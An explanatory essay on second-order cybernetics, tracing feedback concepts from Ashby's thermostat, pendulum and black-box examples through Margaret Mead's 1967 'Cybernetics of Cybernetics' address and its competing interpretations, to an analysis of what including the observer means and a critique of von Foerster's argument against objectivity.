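# Second-order cybernetics and the inclusion of the observer in the observed system

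## Cybernetics before the observer was included

Cybernetics is the study of systems that regulate themselves by responding to the results of their own actions. It took shape in the 1940s among engineers, mathematicians, physiologists and anthropologists who found that they were building much the same models of machines, nervous systems and societies. Second-order cybernetics is a later branch. It starts from the fact that somebody always describes, designs or steers the system, and it holds that the description should include this person, the observer.

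An observer is anyone who draws the boundary of a system, picks its variables and describes how they behave, whether a scientist, a designer or an ordinary user. Heinz von Foerster, who named second-order cybernetics in the 1970s, called the older work first-order cybernetics, the study of observed systems, which leaves out the observer. The later arguments are hard to understand without the older concepts, most of which a household thermostat can illustrate.

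### A thermostat at 20 degrees

In feedback, the result of an action becomes input to the next action. A thermostat that holds a living room at 20 degrees is a simple example. A sensor measures the air temperature, and a comparator subtracts the reading from the target. The difference is the error signal, so at 16 degrees the error is 4. This signal drives an effector, here the boiler and its radiators, which warms the room. The warmer air changes the sensor's reading, and the loop repeats. In older wall thermostats, a bimetallic coil serves as both sensor and comparator. Dubberly and Pangaro, in an essay for a Walker Art Center exhibition catalogue, describe how the coil contracts and expands with the temperature, switching the furnace on and off.

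A coil of that kind turns the heat fully on or fully off, so the room drifts a little above and below its target. The arithmetic is cleaner for a heater that works harder when the error is larger. Suppose that in each quarter of an hour it closes half of the remaining gap. With x for the temperature now and x′ for the temperature a quarter of an hour later,

x′ = x + ½(20 − x).

A thermostat set to 20 degrees that halves the gap at each step takes a room from 16 degrees to 18, then 19, then 19.5. If an open window drops the room to 12, the next values after the window is shut are 16, 18 and 19. At 20, nothing changes. Engineers call this feedback negative because the correction fed back around the loop reduces the error. If the thermostat is wired backwards, so that a cold room sets off cooling, the temperature goes from 16 to 14, 11 and 6.5. The feedback is then positive, because the gap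 grows at every step.

A correctly wired thermostat is a goal-directed system because its behaviour keeps reducing the gap between its present state and a target state. This definition doesn't require the thermostat to have wishes or foresight. It follows the 1943 paper about purpose by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, which Dubberly and Pangaro treat as the founding paper of the field. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist Ashby (1956) described goal-seeking as one example of behaviour that is stable around an equilibrium, meaning a state that the system's own rule of change leaves unchanged. He added that stability is not always desirable. Burning petrol, for example, returns to burning after being partly extinguished, even when people want the fire out. The formula can show which state a system returns to, but someone else has to judge whether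 that state is desirable.

Ashby was also wary of making too much of feedback. He counted it as present whenever two parts each affect the other. People who built real equipment objected that an ordinary pendulum would then have feedback between its position and its momentum, even though no wire connects them. Ashby thought the dispute unnecessary. The idea works well for two parts in a loop, but four parts that all affect one another already contain twenty loops, and knowing the properties of all twenty does not give complete knowledge of the system. The sign of a loop can also mislead. In his example x′ = ½y and y′ = ½x, a rise in either variable raises the other, which suggests that both will grow without limit. But if the system starts at (10, 10), it moves to (5, 5) and continues down towards (0, 0). He advised following the states of the whole system rather than arguing from the sign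 of a loop.

### The Macy conferences and Wiener's book

From 1946 to 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation organised ten conferences on feedback and circular causation in biological and social systems. Circular causation means that A affects B, B affects C, and C affects A. More than twenty-five people took part, including the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann, the communication theorist Claude Shannon, and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired the conferences. The young von Foerster became chief editor of the proceedings, partly to improve his English, according to *Second-order Cybernetics* (Scott, 2004).

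Wiener's *Cybernetics: or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine* came out in 1948, partly as a result of the early meetings. He took the name from the Greek word for a steersman, which is also the source of "governor". A steersman corrects for wind and tide much as the thermostat corrects for a cold night. Wiener thought the book "more or less technical", but it attracted public attention and made him famous. The conferences adopted his word as their title.

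The idea could spread so widely because Wiener described control in terms of messages rather than materials. He argued that when someone gives an order and receives a signal of compliance, it makes no difference to them whether the signal passed through a machine or a person. The same diagram could therefore describe a gun-aiming device, a reflex or a firm. Scott recounts that engineers, neurologists, psychologists and economists already had similar models under different names. Cybernetics gave them a common vocabulary. During the 1950s and 1960s, its concepts entered psychology, embryology, the study of animal communication and family therapy, and the management theorist Stafford Beer used them to model businesses.

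Scott cautions that a model does not become correct because several disciplines share it, and that it still has to be coherent and useful in each. This caution matters most for societies. Anyone in the living room can read both the thermometer and the dial, but in a family or a national economy, people disagree about which variable the system holds steady and at what value. The analyst has to choose both before the diagram means anything.

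### A system as a list of variables

Ashby showed that the analyst supplies such an answer in physics as well. His example is a pendulum 40 centimetres long. An experimenter draws it 30 degrees to one side, lets go and records its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30, 10 and −24 degrees, the last on the far side, so it seems that 10 is followed by −24. To check, the experimenter releases the pendulum from 10 degrees, and a quarter of a second later it is at 3. The same state has led to two different successors, so the experimenter cannot predict the next angle from the current one.

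The remedy is to redefine the system. In Ashby's working sense, a system is "a list of variables", although he wrote that the first impulse is to point at the pendulum and call it the system. Any material object has infinitely many variables, and nobody studies them all. A pendulum has a length and a position, but also a temperature, an electrical conductivity, a surface film of moisture and some bacteria. The experimenter's most common task is to vary the list until each state has only one successor. Angle alone fails this test, as does angle with the mass of the bob. Angle with angular velocity succeeds because it distinguishes the two runs at 10 degrees, where the pendulum was already moving in the first and at rest in the second.

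Some missing variables have been great discoveries. Feeding experiments on rats gave inconsistent results until Gowland Hopkins identified vitamins. Others are as minor as a loose screw. The scientist keeps revising the list of variables until the behaviour becomes regular, and sets aside as chaotic any behaviour that never does. Ashby himself concluded, "It is we who decide, ultimately, what we will accept as 'machine-like'".

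Ashby's argument is more restrictive than that sentence suggests. The experimenter can propose any list, but the pendulum's behaviour rules out most of them because only certain sets of facts give each state a single successor. Finding those sets can be hard work. Ashby also held that scientists pick out the facts relevant to "some main interest that is already given".

More than one list of variables may remain, and the choice between them then affects even the simplest description of what a system does. When a searchlight accurately follows an aircraft, its angle relative to the ground varies widely, while its angle relative to the aircraft stays at zero. One observer can therefore report movement and another constancy, and both are right because they have chosen different variables.

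### The black box

The black box is the extreme case of this reasoning. It began as a problem in electrical engineering. An engineer is given a sealed box and has to work out what he can about its contents by applying any voltages he likes to the input terminals and watching the output terminals. The problem sometimes arose in practice, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby thought that a psychologist studying a rat in a maze and a child learning to work a door handle were in the same position.

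He asked the reader to suppose that the box has fallen from a flying saucer, so that nobody knows anything about it. The experimenter can prod it, photograph it or take its temperature. By doing so he couples himself to the box, since he acts on it and it affects him and his instruments, and the two form a system with feedback. Any real object can be acted on, and can affect him, in an indefinite number of ways, so he must also decide, at least provisionally, what to count as input and what as output.

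The experimenter gets a dated record, which Ashby called the protocol. At 11.18 he does nothing and the box hums at 240 cycles a second. At 11.19 he pushes a switch marked K, and the note rises to 480. At 11.20 he accidentally pushes another button and the box grows 20 degrees hotter. Everything he can learn about the box comes from rearranging this protocol. If it is long enough, he can sort the entries, see what follows each combination of input and output, and test whether the behaviour is regular. If the behaviour is not regular, he can add variables to the list, as a chemist does after discovering that traces of chloride matter, or he can settle for regularity in the averages.

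Ashby's standard textbook thus already had the experimenter inside the loop in 1956. The flying-saucer protocol is in the first person, with "I did nothing" among its entries. A few lines later Ashby replaces it with pairs of letters, one for the input state and one for the output state, which omit the person who chose the inputs. This omission matters little while the box is still unknown. Ashby remarked that the experimenter needs no skill at the start and that throwing dice would be as good a way as any to choose the next input. An input chosen by dice does not depend on what the box has just done. Once the experimenter begins to learn, however, each output influences what he tries next, and the paired letters record his choices but not the reasons for them.

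### What the thermostat's description leaves out

Ashby acknowledged a second limit. He wrote that before any regulation can begin, we must know what is important and what is wanted, and in his book he treats both as already settled by "outside considerations". For example, one device must keep an incubating room hot and another must keep a refrigerating room cold. The designer is given the essential variables (E), their acceptable states (η), the environment (T) and the disturbances (D) that could push E out of η, and must build a regulator (R) that keeps E inside η. For the living room, an installer needs to know only that E is the air temperature, η is 20 degrees with some tolerance, T is the room, D is the weather, and R is the thermostat with its boiler.

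The diagram does not show who set the temperature to 20 degrees. A landlord who pays for the gas and a tenant who sits still all day may want different temperatures, but the diagram looks the same whichever of them chose the setting.

A description of a thermostat as a feedback loop does not record who chose temperature as the variable. Comfort also depends on draughts, damp and clothing, and a sensor in the hall regulates only the hall. A thermostat that regulates the wrong variable can work perfectly for years, holding the hall at 20 degrees while the bedroom stays cold. Ashby's test would not reveal this problem, because it checks only whether a list of variables predicts the system's behaviour. It can identify a bad list of variables for a pendulum, because predictions from that list fail, but not a list that predicts well and omits what the occupants care about.

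When an occupant who feels too warm opens a window, the standard description treats this as a disturbance, like a change in the weather. When another turns the dial to 22, it treats this as a new target from outside. Yet both people are responding to what the thermostat has done to the room. Suppose a family gets used to 20 degrees, puts its jumpers away, finds 20 chilly and turns the dial to 21. The family and the thermostat affect each other, which is Ashby's own criterion for feedback, but the usual diagram of sensor, comparison, error signal and effector does not include this loop. A log of the error signal would suggest good control, with the error close to zero all winter, while the target crept upwards.

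An engineer could treat the occupants as additional variables, write a rule for how the dial setting changes with the temperature, and study the enlarged system in the old way. Ashby's method permits this, and he recommended redrawing a system's boundaries when the first attempt gives trouble. This is sensible for many purposes, but the enlarged system still leaves out the person who chose its variables.

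Scott maintains that the first cyberneticians understood from the earliest discussions that an observer distinguishes a system as such. He was a colleague of some of the people he praises and calls his history a personal one, but Ashby's chapters on the pendulum and the black box support his claim. Ashby acknowledged the observer's choices, then turned to designing regulators.

Others continued to study the observer's role. Von Foerster, a professor of electrical engineering, founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958 and made it the main centre for this work. Gordon Pask, who ran a research company in Surrey, studied how people and machines learn and based a theory of conversation on the results. Bateson held that an organism and its environment form a single circuit, and that the person studying them is part of it. Mead, who had been married to Bateson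 and had attended the Macy meetings with him, wanted cyberneticians to apply their principles to their own organisations.

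## Margaret Mead's address to the American Society for Cybernetics

Mead made this case in 1967, at the first annual symposium of the American Society for Cybernetics (ASC). Second-order cyberneticians usually trace their subject to her talk. It is often dated 1968, the year it was published as "Cybernetics of Cybernetics" in the first eleven pages of the symposium proceedings, *Purposive Systems*, which von Foerster edited with three colleagues.

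*Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes* (Sweeting, 2025) reports that Mead had given her remarks no title, and that von Foerster supplied one because she was away on fieldwork and he could not reach her. Sweeting lists the transcript among her papers at the Library of Congress as "Comments at First Annual Symposium of the American Society for Cybernetics". Von Foerster reused his title for a 1974 book by students at the Biological Computer Laboratory and for a short paper of 1979. Mead discussed cybernetics examining itself only near the end of her talk, although the title suggests that this was her main subject.

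### A shared language and an automated society

Mead began with her expertise as an anthropologist. She had studied very small, isolated communities in great detail and thought of them as living models from which one could sometimes build larger, more formal ones. She then recalled the Macy group of the late 1940s, whose members had called their set of ideas "feedback", then "teleological mechanisms" (mechanisms that pursue goals), and finally "cybernetics". They had hoped for a language precise enough to deal with complex human problems and abstract enough for any discipline to use, and they had expected joint research to follow. "Instead, the whole thing fragmented," she told the symposium, in a paragraph that the society later reprinted as *A quote from Margaret Mead's 1967 'Cybernetics of Cybernetics'*.

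Mead's verdict is gloomier than Scott's account of concepts spreading into psychology, family therapy and management, but the two are compatible, since a vocabulary can spread widely while the people who use it stop working together. *The cybernetics scare and the origins of the internet*, in Baltic Worlds, criticizes the common terms for masking differences in the nature and scale of what they described, so that biological, technological and social problems all seemed to have similar solutions.

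Mead next considered how the language was affecting the societies that used it. In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party had declared cybernetics one of the major tools for creating a communist society. She feared that the Soviet system might become "totally cyberneticized", with thousands of giant computers linked together to control everything within its borders and possibly outside them. *Cybernetics's Reflexive Turns* (Krippendorff, 2008) quotes her more hopeful suggestion that in the West cybernetics could serve as "a form of communication in a world of increasing specialization", which might help people handle the complexity that automated systems were adding to their lives.

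Krippendorff, a communication scholar who was in the audience, adds that Mead saw automation making societies less governable. Ashby's arithmetic offers a possible reason. Four parts that all affect one another contain twenty loops, so a country full of automated institutions that react to one another contains far more than any ministry could follow. This is hard to reconcile with Mead's fear of total Soviet control, because a state that automated everything would also have to govern the result. Krippendorff believes that this difficulty eventually undermined the Soviet Union, but he says so only in passing, without evidence.

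### Atlanta, 1955

The part that made the talk famous starts on the ninth of its eleven printed pages. Mead described a meeting in Atlanta in December 1955, one of several at which scientists founded what is now the International Society for the Systems Sciences. They studied general systems theory, the search for principles that hold for systems of every kind. She found the organisers going through "a perfectly stereotyped, conventional, and uninspired rigmarole". She suggested that they use their theory to predict what kind and size of society they wanted, how it would grow and how it would connect with the rest of science. They rejected the idea out of hand.

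*Living in cybernetics* (Glanville, 2015) reprints at length the 1967 version, in which Mead says she was "slapped down without mercy". The laughter comes from a version she told in 1974, in which the founders ask whether she means they should think about themselves. In that version she also concedes that what anyone then knew from cybernetics "was not much". Sweeting cites no other witness, and the earliest telling he quotes came twelve years after the event. It is also uncertain whether the founders objected to the idea itself. Mead said nobody in the room knew who she was, and treated the episode as a lesson in how cranky a new idea seems without a well-known person behind it.

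She then put the same challenge to the ASC, asking its members to consider "technically and carefully, what in thunder we are founding". She asked how many members they wanted, which groups to recruit from, and which to avoid. She also asked how the society could keep its membership from aging until young people no longer wanted to join because they could not communicate with the members. She suggested that it might plan to disband in ten years, with the option of extending that date as in any contract. Finally, she asked how it would communicate across national and ideological lines, above all with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and when it was likely to need "either death or transformation".

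Ageing shows how literally one can take the request to treat the society as a system. Imagine a society of 100 members with an average age of 50. Each year everyone gets a year older, ten members of average age leave, and ten people join. If the recruits are 30, the average next year is

x′ = 0.9(x + 1) + 0.1 × 30.

The average age falls from 50 to 48.9 after one year and to just under 43 after ten, and it settles at 39. If the members instead recruit people of their own age, whom they probably find easier to talk to, the average rises by a year every year and reaches 60 after ten. The number of members stays at 100 in both cases, so a treasurer who looked only at subscriptions would not notice the membership ageing.

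Up to this point the exercise is ordinary cybernetics, and an outside consultant could do it. Ashby left the choice of what to regulate to "outside considerations", and someone who installs a thermostat can leave the room. The ASC's members, however, had to set the target for a system they belonged to. They had to decide what the society was for, and the rule they chose would determine who joined and therefore who had a say in the next rule.

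### A letter from Ceylon

In a 1976 interview with Bateson, Mead traced her Atlanta proposal to their correspondence before the Macy conferences. She recalled that Bateson, who was overseas at the time, had proposed "that we plan an organization in relation to its purposes". Later writers repeated the remark without identifying the letter. Sweeting searched Mead's papers in 2024 and found typed extracts from a letter Bateson sent on 7 December 1944 from Ceylon, where he was serving with the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency.

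The letter concerns a training programme for anthropologists who would study culture and personality. Bateson wanted their insights to become standard in international relations within twenty years, and he wanted "men of good will" to apply them faster than "the bastards", whom he considered quicker on the uptake. But he also worried about growing too fast. He wrote that people usually let an organisation grow until it became unstable and then reorganised it, and that planning for growth was, as far as he knew, a new idea. He worked through the ratios of staff to students, of teaching to fieldwork and of new members to existing ones. He wanted newcomers to arrive gradually, so that the organisation's culture could shape them before they shaped it.

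Bateson wrote several times that the programme should grow "along Galilean lines". Sweeting is not certain what Bateson meant, but suggests he may have been thinking of the psychologist Kurt Lewin's contrast between Aristotelian and Galilean ways of thinking. More tentatively, Sweeting suggests Galileo's work on scale. An animal that doubles in height while keeping its proportions weighs eight times as much, but its bones have only four times the cross-sectional area, so each square centimetre of bone carries twice the load. Organisations have a comparable problem, since growing from twenty people to forty roughly quadruples the number of pairs who might need to talk to each other, from 190 to 780.

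Sweeting says only that this "may have been" the correspondence Mead was remembering. The date and place fit, the themes match hers, and she evidently thought the passages important enough to type out. But none of the extracts Sweeting quotes contains the phrase about planning an organisation in relation to its purposes, and Bateson did not point out the circular form of his own plan. If this was the correspondence, Mead's questions about size, recruitment and growth are older than the word "cybernetics" and began as practical advice on running a school. By 1967 Bateson had come to deeply distrust conscious purpose, even when it was well meant.

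### Rival readings

Von Foerster took from the talk the idea of a science that applies to itself, and developed it into a study of observing systems. Sweeting quotes him crediting Mead with "speaking about cybernetics in a cybernetical way". The Atlanta story supports the idea of self-application, since the proposal that the founders thought silly was to apply their ideas "to ITSELF", but it gives little support to the study of observing systems. Glanville points out that only the closing passage of the talk deals with the cybernetics of cybernetics, and that its examples concern management and society rather than observation. Von Foerster seems to have known that he was adding something, because he told Krippendorff privately that he had clarified Mead's "somewhat confused ideas". He came closer to her in the 1979 paper, where he argued that an observer who enters a system should be allowed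 to stipulate his own purpose, as founders do when they ask what their society is for.

Krippendorff emphasizes the earlier pages of the address. In his view, Mead was asking cyberneticians to take responsibility for how their systems were changing society. Sociologists marginalize such effects as unintended consequences, and economists call them externalities, but she wanted cybernetics to treat them as part of its subject. He compares her with McCulloch, who had suggested in 1945 that physicists should explain themselves in terms of physics and thought that doing so would turn them into neurophysiologists. Mead was concerned with how a discipline affects the people around it rather than with the logical puzzle that McCulloch saw.

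This reading covers more of the talk than von Foerster's, including the Soviet computers and the automated institutions. It also fits the closing questions, where Mead refers to "a world which is making demands", some of which the society should respond to. Krippendorff was present in 1967, but this adds limited support because he says he reached his view by rereading the text. The sentences he quotes express a fear and a hope, while the call to take responsibility comes from his paraphrase. That call is a reasonable inference, since Mead moves from the effects of cybernetics on society to what a society of cyberneticians ought to do, but she is less explicit than he suggests.

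Glanville, who was president of the ASC from 2009 to 2014, thought Mead was asking cyberneticians to be consistent by behaving like the systems they describe. Since those systems work by interaction, he thought cyberneticians should hold conversations rather than only deliver papers. He called second-order cybernetics a "weak version" of what she had proposed, because it restricts itself to the observer. Her questions about the society's own communications support his reading. His further claim that cybernetics should avoid "application" is harder to find in her words. He argued that application imposes one thing on another and puts understanding above action, when each should inform the other. But she said the founders in Atlanta refused to "apply" their ideas to themselves, and in 1974 she used the same verb for what she had wanted them to do. She asked for predictions and laws of growth,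 and nothing in her wording suggests that she objected to using a theory this way.

Paul Pangaro, co-author of the catalogue essay on the thermostat, drew a more impatient conclusion in 2016. Sweeting quotes him urging cyberneticians to stop talking only among themselves, choose a problem and "Act in the world. Now." Mead imagined a society formed for a short, definite period from "the people to do what needs to be done", which comes close to a project team. But she named no problem for it to solve, and most of her questions, about who should take part and for how long, come before that choice. Following Glanville would mean starting with how the society meets, while following Pangaro would mean starting with a task outside it. Both are compatible with Mead's text, because she connects the society's form to its purpose but leaves the purpose open.

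### What the societies did with the challenge

Mead continued to promote her idea at board meetings of the systems society that had turned her down in 1955. Richard Ericson, who became its president in 1978, the year she died, took up the idea in his presidential address of 1979. He thought that the society, by then a quarter of a century old, should ask where it stood in its life cycle, and that it was "in considerable need of self-renewal". He proposed action research, in which researchers work with an organisation on its problems and learn from the attempt. Parts of the society would work with outside organisations on real tasks, which would also revive the society. Sweeting thinks Ericson was right that such projects can produce excitement, but adds that they are hard to sustain, for the reasons of size and identity that Bateson had raised in 1944.

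On *Context*, a page for a competition to find new ways of running the American Society for Cybernetics, the society admits that Mead's suggestion "received little attention", while von Foerster's title became well known in its own right. It also concedes that its operation could be seen as convention-bound, "which is particularly odd for a cybernetic society". Robert Martin replied below the page that as membership chair he had automated as much of the yearly membership drive as possible, and that he was more likely to answer a mailing list than a blog that required a password. His reply is a modest contribution, but it addresses Mead's question about keeping the communication system alive. A channel that takes effort to use gets fewer replies, which leaves the society with less feedback to steer by.

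The largest experiment came under Glanville, when the ASC began running its conferences as conversations. Starting with a 2010 meeting at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, the programme could change as topics and questions came up. Glanville also applied the approach to the society's administration, including the updating of its by-laws. Precedents included an "anti-conference" organised by Beer and Pask and a 1968 conference on conscious purpose that Bateson chaired. Mead had studied small conferences with Paul Byers, and their book about them came out in 1968, the year her address was published.

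Sweeting describes the experience as both frustrating and exciting, since people had to unlearn their habits as conference-goers. He judges that the meetings demonstrated cybernetic principles much more effectively than conventional presentations do. He was well placed to see this but is hardly neutral, because Glanville was one of his doctoral supervisors, the two edited the papers of the 2010 conference together, and Sweeting's own paper was a memorial lecture for Glanville. He gives no measure of what participants learned or of whether the society worked better afterwards. The new format addressed Mead's concern with communication but little of the rest of her list. Neither Sweeting nor Glanville reports a target membership, figures for members' ages or a planned closing date. Mead thought the society might plan to close in ten years, but it later held a fiftieth-anniversary conference,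 and Glanville wrote *Living in cybernetics* to justify the conference's theme.

In that paper Glanville acknowledged that cyberneticians had spent about forty years lamenting their loss of recognition and influence, and that appeals to powerful people had failed. He proposed that they follow the example of Alcoholics Anonymous, which relies on "attraction rather than persuasion", and let others see how they lived and worked. Pangaro became president in 2021 and again directed the society's attention beyond itself. With Kate Doyle and many others, he organised work on a set of "wicked challenges", large public problems that resist any agreed definition.

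## What it means to include the observer

Von Foerster turned Mead's request into the definition of a field, using a distinction that Scott dates to 1974. First-order cybernetics was "the cybernetics of observed systems" and second-order cybernetics "the cybernetics of observing systems". According to Krippendorff, the 1974 book offered only these two phrases, and much of the reasoning came later, in aphorisms and interviews. *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* (von Foerster, 1979), a short evening address to a conference, is an early statement of that reasoning.

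"Observing systems" can mean either systems that observe or the act of observing systems. A biologist who studies how a frog's eye detects flies can describe a system that observes without mentioning herself. Glanville later suggested a clearer wording, in which first-order cybernetics concerns the observer *of* the system and second-order cybernetics concerns the observer *in* the system. This wording still doesn't specify what being "in" the system involves.

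The 1979 address begins with a sentence from the Chilean neurophysiologist Humberto Maturana, "Anything said is said by an observer." Von Foerster added what he called a corollary, "Anything said is said to an observer." He expected some listeners to find Maturana's sentence trivial, and reminded them of a colleague's remark that a tautology can be surprisingly informative. The corollary does not strictly follow from Maturana's sentence, since a person muttering alone has a listener only if the speaker counts as one. From the two sentences, von Foerster drew three concepts that depend on one another: observers who make descriptions, the language that connects them, and the society that any two of them begin to form. He compared the three with the chicken, the egg and the rooster, none of which comes first.

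In *The Biological Metaphor of a Second-Order Observer and the Sociological Discourse*, Leydesdorff (2009) explains that von Foerster and Maturana meant slightly different things by "observer". For von Foerster, the observer is an assumption that comes with any talk of observation. Maturana tried to explain how observers arise in nature, among organisms whose nervous systems have shaped one another through repeated interaction. In von Foerster's sense, "include the observer" is mainly a rule about how to write descriptions, whereas Maturana's observer is also something to investigate. Leydesdorff points out that another observer can do this from outside.

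### Five claims in one phrase

"Including the observer" covers at least five claims, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others.

- The observer selects the system by drawing its boundary and choosing its variables (selection).
- The observer's own properties, such as senses, concepts and instruments, shape the description (perspective).
- Observing changes what the observer is looking at (disturbance).
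- A theory of observers must cover the person who wrote it (self-application).
- The observer takes part in the system and is answerable for the effects (participation).

Ashby's pendulum has already illustrated selection. The other claims need different evidence, and they do not hold equally well everywhere.

### A thermometer in a small cup

Imagine a cup holding 20 grams of water at 80 degrees. Someone puts in a thermometer that is at 20 degrees and needs as much heat to warm up as one gram of water does. If no heat escapes, the water and the thermometer settle at

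T = (20 × 80 + 1 × 20) / 21 ≈ 77.1.

The thermometer cools the water by almost three degrees, then correctly measures the new temperature. In a 20-litre bucket, the same thermometer would lower the temperature by only 0.003 of a degree. Glanville regards first-order cybernetics as a limiting case of second-order cybernetics, adequate when the observed system's effect on the observer is weak enough to ignore. The bucket example suggests that the observer's effect on the system must also be weak enough to ignore.

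Even in the cup, the experimenter can correct for the disturbance. The heat that the thermometer gained is the heat that the water lost, so the original temperature was

77.1 + (1/20) × (77.1 − 20) ≈ 80.

A heavier thermometer, equivalent to three grams of water, would read 72.2, and the same reasoning would again give 80. Krippendorff concludes from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle that whenever observing affects an object, we can no longer accurately determine what the object was like beforehand. The cup is a counterexample. Heisenberg's limit applies to pairs of quantities such as a particle's position and momentum, not to every measurement that disturbs something.

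The cup example involves selection, because somebody decided to measure temperature rather than, say, salt. It also involves perspective, because a thermometer marked in whole degrees cannot show the change in the bucket. Self-application barely applies, because the theory of heat covers the thermometer and the physicist's warm hand but does not try to explain how physicists write theories. Participation matters only when somebody uses the reading, as a parent does before putting a baby in the bath.

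### An anthropologist in a village

An anthropologist who counts quarrels in a village has no such equation. People may quarrel less in front of a stranger, or start a quarrel to win her support. They may also read her book and behave differently because of it. This effect of a description on the thing it describes is called reflexivity. It does not occur with the cup, because nothing written about the water changes how the water behaves.

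Mead and Bateson argued about the anthropologist's choices in an interview with Stewart Brand, editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, published in his magazine *CoEvolution Quarterly* in the summer of 1976. Jamie Allen recounts the argument in the *History of Anthropology Review*. The couple had taken some 25,000 photographs and shot 22,000 feet of film in Bali in the late 1930s. Bateson now disliked cameras that ran unattended on tripods. He said he would want to be over there with the camera if Brand reached behind his back to scratch himself. Mead replied that from over there he would not see Brand kicking the cat under the table.

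Bateson and Mead both accepted that a camera selects, and Bateson thought it would record only one per cent of what happened anyway. Mead preferred the tripod because other people could return to a long, steady sequence and analyse it again, as researchers had done with the Balinese material for twenty-five years. Other people can therefore check an analysis of what was filmed, but not what happened out of shot. Like a handheld camera, a tripod is in the village, where somebody has to choose its position and the villagers can see it. Allen nevertheless sees the tripod as standing outside the system and the handheld camera as moving within it.

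During the same interview Bateson drew a diagram of the difference between engineers and the early cyberneticians. One part shows an engineer outside a box with an input and an output. The other shows a larger circuit that runs through organism and environment, with the names of Wiener, Bateson and Mead inside. Brand remarked that the engineer was outside the box and Wiener inside it, and Bateson agreed that he was inside as well. (Allen attributes the whole exchange to Bateson, but in the transcript Brand makes the remark about the engineer.) The diagram clearly shows participation, because the people who study the circuit are part of it. It does not establish self-application, because something can be part of a system without having a theory of that system, and the diagram does not show anyone drawing it.

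Sociologists distinguish a participant's view from an outsider's, and the same researcher can move between them. Leydesdorff proposes treating the range of observations that different positions allow as an uncertainty, which gives researchers an expectation they can test. Suppose a fieldworker who spends her days in the kitchens records nine quarrels in a week, while a colleague who sits with the village council records two. If they change places and the colleague now records nine in the kitchens, the difference came from where they sat. If the fieldworker instead records nine at the council, the difference came from her, perhaps because she counts any raised voice as a quarrel. The test is rough, since villagers may behave differently with each visitor, but it lets researchers investigate the observer's contribution.

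The anthropologist also takes part in village life. She pays some people for information and not others, and officials may use her report to decide where to build a road. She is responsible for such effects to the extent that she could foresee or prevent them. Her responsibility depends on what she does in the village and with her report, and she would have it even if her account were entirely accurate.

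### A brain that writes about brains

The case for applying a theory to itself is strongest in the study of the brain. Von Foerster (2003) argues in *Understanding Understanding* that, because it takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, such a theory must account for its own writing if it has "any aspirations for completeness".

The condition is reasonable. A theory of digestion applies to the physiologist who wrote it, and a theory that explained how brains in general form thoughts and write sentences would likewise apply to its author. It would not have to predict its own text word for word. The condition can still expose a bad theory. If a psychologist claimed that all behaviour consists of reflexes to whatever is present at the moment, it would be fair to ask how such reflexes could produce the psychologist's own book. The condition covers only theories that aim to be complete, so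 a good theory of colour vision need not explain authorship.

Von Foerster thought that scientists had kept observers out of their theories because they were afraid of paradox. A sentence that refers to itself can be paradoxical, as "I am a liar" is, and Bertrand Russell's theory of types excluded such sentences. But some self-referential sentences, such as "This sentence has five words," are true and involve no paradox. Von Foerster believed that new calculi of recursion and self-reference had made it possible to study self-reference rigorously.

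The other claims apply to the brain in more ordinary ways. An electrode can damage the tissue it records from, and a theorist's brain presumably limits the theories she can think of. Participation is harder to derive from the brain. Von Foerster says that a theory of the brain has to account for its own writing, then that its writer has to account for herself, and that the cybernetician likewise has to account for his or her own activity. But "account for" can mean explaining how an act happened, as a theory does, or giving other people reasons for it, as a person does. A complete neuroscience might explain every movement the writer made in writing her theory without showing whether she should have published it. People also answered for their conduct long before anyone had a theory of the brain. The argument from the brain therefore supports self-application, but not the conclusion that observers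 are answerable for what they do.

### Obscenity and the argument against objectivity

In 1979, von Foerster used obscenity as an example. He mocked US Supreme Court justices for periodically trying to list the properties that make an object or act obscene. If Mr. X calls a painting obscene, he said, "we know a lot about Mr. X but very little about the painting". He said a law based on such a list would be "dangerous nonsense".

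This is good evidence for perspective, since people with equally good eyesight disagree about the same picture. But we learn little about the painting mainly because von Foerster gives only one verdict. Suppose Mr X calls a nude obscene but doesn't object to a painting of a bowl of fruit, while Mrs Y objects to neither. We can learn something about the two viewers from their disagreement over the nude, and something about the paintings from Mr X's different verdicts, since the same man judged both. Obscenity seems to be a relation between a work and its viewers, much as being poisonous is a relation between a substance and an organism. Chocolate can poison a dog at a dose that is harmless to a person, so a warning label for dog owners makes sense.

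American law had moved some way towards this view six years before von Foerster's address. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court included an observer in the definition of obscenity by making it depend partly on how an average person would judge the work by community standards. Somebody then has to decide which community counts and who is average in it, a problem that von Foerster's example leaves out. A judge who decides this may determine whether a gallery can show a picture, even though the picture itself stays the same.

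For von Foerster, the mistake about obscenity came from a wider "delusion", objectivity. He defined it as the principle that "the properties of the observer shall not enter the description of his observations". His argument, which he repeats in *Understanding Understanding*, has four steps:

1. Objectivity requires that the observer's properties stay out of the description.
2. The abilities to observe and to describe are themselves properties of the observer.
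3. Without these abilities there would be no observation and no description.
4. No description can therefore meet the requirement, so the claim to objectivity is nonsense.

He added that the negation of a nonsensical proposition is also nonsensical, so it would not help to embrace "subjectivity" instead.

The argument depends on what "enter" means. The observer's abilities enter every description in the sense that nobody could produce one without them. The principle in step 1, however, is about whether a description's content depends on who wrote it. Writing "the water was at 80 degrees" requires the ability to read a scale, but another author with that ability could have written the same sentence. The claim that "a description needs a describer" therefore doesn't show that the content depends on who the describer is.

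Even if the first three steps were sound, "nonsense" would be too strong, because an instruction that nobody can follow is still meaningful. We understand "describe this without having any abilities" well enough to see that it is impossible. If observers' properties can never stay out of a description, then it is true that they always enter it. This is von Foerster's own view, so he has reason to welcome the negation of the principle rather than dismiss it.

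A defender of von Foerster can strengthen step 2 by arguing that an observer needs particular senses, concepts and interests, and that these determine which distinctions a description can make. Ashby's experimenter, for example, could try different lists of variables but had to use one. The observer's properties then affect the content of a description as well as making it possible, which rules out objectivity as von Foerster defined it.

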